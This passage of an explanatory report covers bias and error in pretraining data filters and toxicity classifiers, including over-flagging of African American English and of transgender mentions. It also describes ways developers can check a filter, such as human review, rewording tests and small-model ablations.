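| Training | Harmless tweets in African American English | All tweets by African American authors | All tweets by white authors |
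|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Alongside a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third only | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Correcting labels worked best, but the classifier still flagged tweets by African American authors about one and a half times as often as tweets by white authors. This comparison assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often. The first column covers only tweets that the original raters called harmless, so it leaves out harmless tweets that they wrongly called toxic.

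The researchers agreed with 84% of the changes in a sample of 50. They warned against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably been trained on little African American English, and recommended recruiting speakers of the dialect as raters. That would directly address how well the labels reflect what people want, but people who speak the same dialect can still disagree about what is offensive.

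Reducing a classifier's reliance on swear words hurt its performance more. The ordinary classifier flagged 65% of the harmless tweets that contained swearing. Debiasing cut this to about 44%, but overall F1 fell from 92 to between 86 and 87. Part of that drop could come from correct predictions being scored as errors because the test labels are biased. Even after debiasing, a frank post about sexual health would be at considerable risk of being wrongly flagged.

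### Several scorers, softer thresholds and retention targets

Developers can also combine scorers that have different faults. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), a paper on an Nvidia web corpus, compares FineWeb-Edu's classifier with one based on DCLM's. It lists the 1,000 websites that supplied the most high-quality pages according to each classifier, and only 368 sites appear on both lists. Keeping pages that either classifier rates highly therefore finds more good text than using one alone.

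This doesn't help with faults that the scorers share. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four pretraining filters and three guardrails (models that screen what an assistant reads and writes) over sentences from the web. Although the guardrails came from organisations on three continents and used different definitions of harm, all three flagged sentences mentioning transgender people more often than those mentioning cisgender people (38% and 22%, 48% and 33%, and 68% and 44%). A list of sexual words used in C4's filter had the same tendency.

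These rates cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged, and the sentences about transgender people may have included more pornography. Still, the three guardrails could all be making the same mistake, so a developer could not take their agreement as proof of harm.

Weighting pages gradually by score, instead of using a single cutoff, limits the damage from small errors. A cutoff drops a page just below it and fully counts a page just above it, while gradual weights give the two pages nearly the same influence. Reflection AI found that the best range of text to keep widened with scale, from the top three of its twenty quality tiers in its smallest tests to the top six in its largest. But if a classifier systematically puts a dialect in lower tiers, the dialect still gets less weight under a gradual schedule. Gradual weights also don't suit a developer who wants to remove weapons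 knowledge, because they keep a little of everything.

Developers can also set retention targets for each subject or group. *Olmo 3* (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and ranked quality within each one, so a page about sport is compared with other pages about sport rather than with encyclopaedia articles. Reflection AI separated mathematics, code and science from other web text before filtering. It later found that a standard set of filtering rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in the technical pages it had kept.

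Retention targets set by topic don't protect a dialect within a topic. A target for the dialect needs a detector, and the one that Deas and colleagues checked often labeled lists of search terms as African American English. A developer who used it could meet the target by keeping spam. Someone also has to choose the targets, and equal retention is not always fair or sensible, since some forums contain more abuse than others.

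### Checks that could expose a bad proxy

Four checks cover different parts of the path from what people want to what the model does.

| Check | Link that it mainly tests |
|---|---|
| People review text on both sides of the threshold | From wants to labels, or from labels to scores, depending on the question they answer |
| A scorer with no role in training grades the filtered text or the model's output | From labels to scores for the text, and from scores to behaviour for the output |
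| The developer rewords text without changing its meaning and scores it again | From labels to scores |
| The developer trains small models with and without the filter | From scores to behaviour |

Human reviewers should check both documents the filter kept and documents it removed at its final threshold. If they answer the same question as the original raters and disagree with the classifier, the classifier has probably learned the labels badly. If they agree with the classifier that a page is rude but still want a model to learn from it, the raters were asked the wrong question.

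Estimating precision this way is fairly easy. In the 10-trillion-token example, assuming documents of similar length, reading 200 random removed documents would give the filter's precision to within about seven percentage points. Finding what the filter missed is much harder, because only about one kept document in 3,000 is harmful. Reviewers should therefore read extra documents that score just below the threshold, and extra documents on subjects where the classifier is likely to fail. The Anthropic team read samples of flagged documents and found that they matched its target, but those samples could not show what the filter had missed.

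Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students what harm could come from keeping or removing each of 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged. For example, Dolma's classifier flagged a description of how a doctor scrapes a wart to examine it. The study deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so 88.5% isn't an estimate of how often filters are wrong on ordinary text. The students also saw only single sentences, and they gave the same answer just 85% of the time. Asking about both kinds of harm is still a good idea, because a question about toxicity alone would miss the harm of removing medical information that patients need.

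A separate scorer guards against the circular grading in Korbak and colleagues' toxicity experiment, but it needs to be trained on different labels. Detoxify and Dolma's toxicity classifier were both trained on Jigsaw's data, so they may well share its errors. People can also serve as the separate scorer, as they did when Welbl and colleagues found that many of Perspective's high scores were false alarms. For a reward model, the test should compare answers to different prompts, since *Poolwise* showed that a model can rank answers to the same prompt accurately and still select poorly across prompts.

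The same problem can affect the text used to test a model. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also tried to keep models from learning medicine. They used one classifier both to filter the corpus and to decide which held-out web pages counted as medical. If the classifier didn't recognise some kind of medical writing, that writing would stay in the corpus but be left out of the medical test pages, so the model could learn from it without the test detecting this. They also tested on PubMed articles and medical exam questions, which didn't depend on the classifier.

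The easiest check is to reword a text and score it again. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz used this method to show that an encyclopaedic style raises quality scores, and Zhou and colleagues applied the same idea to dialect by translating tweets. For a toxicity classifier, a developer could rewrite forum posts about sexual health in clinical language. A large fall in the scores would suggest that the classifier is responding to vocabulary. Human raters should also compare the two versions, because rewriting may make a page clearer or change what it says. If the raters also prefer the clinical version for its tone alone, the error is in the labels.

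Developers can only find out what a filter does to a model by training one on the filtered data, as Anthropic's two-step filter demonstrated. The models being compared should see the same amount of text, or the developer may mistake the effect of having less data for the effect of the filter. Besides running benchmarks, the developer should measure loss on text in different dialects, count how often the model mentions different groups, and check whether it can still recognise abuse.

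Results from small models can be misleading about large ones. In Mohri's experiments, most filters helped a 15-million-parameter model but hurt a sufficiently trained 330-million-parameter model. Reflection AI therefore tests each change at several sizes and looks at the trend. It also shrinks the available data along with the model, so that a small model repeats its text about as often as the final one will. Otherwise, the small model would never run out of good text, and a strict filter would look better than it should. The developer should also repeat the comparison after some post-training, since Maini and colleagues' filtered model looked worse than the unfiltered one only after further training.
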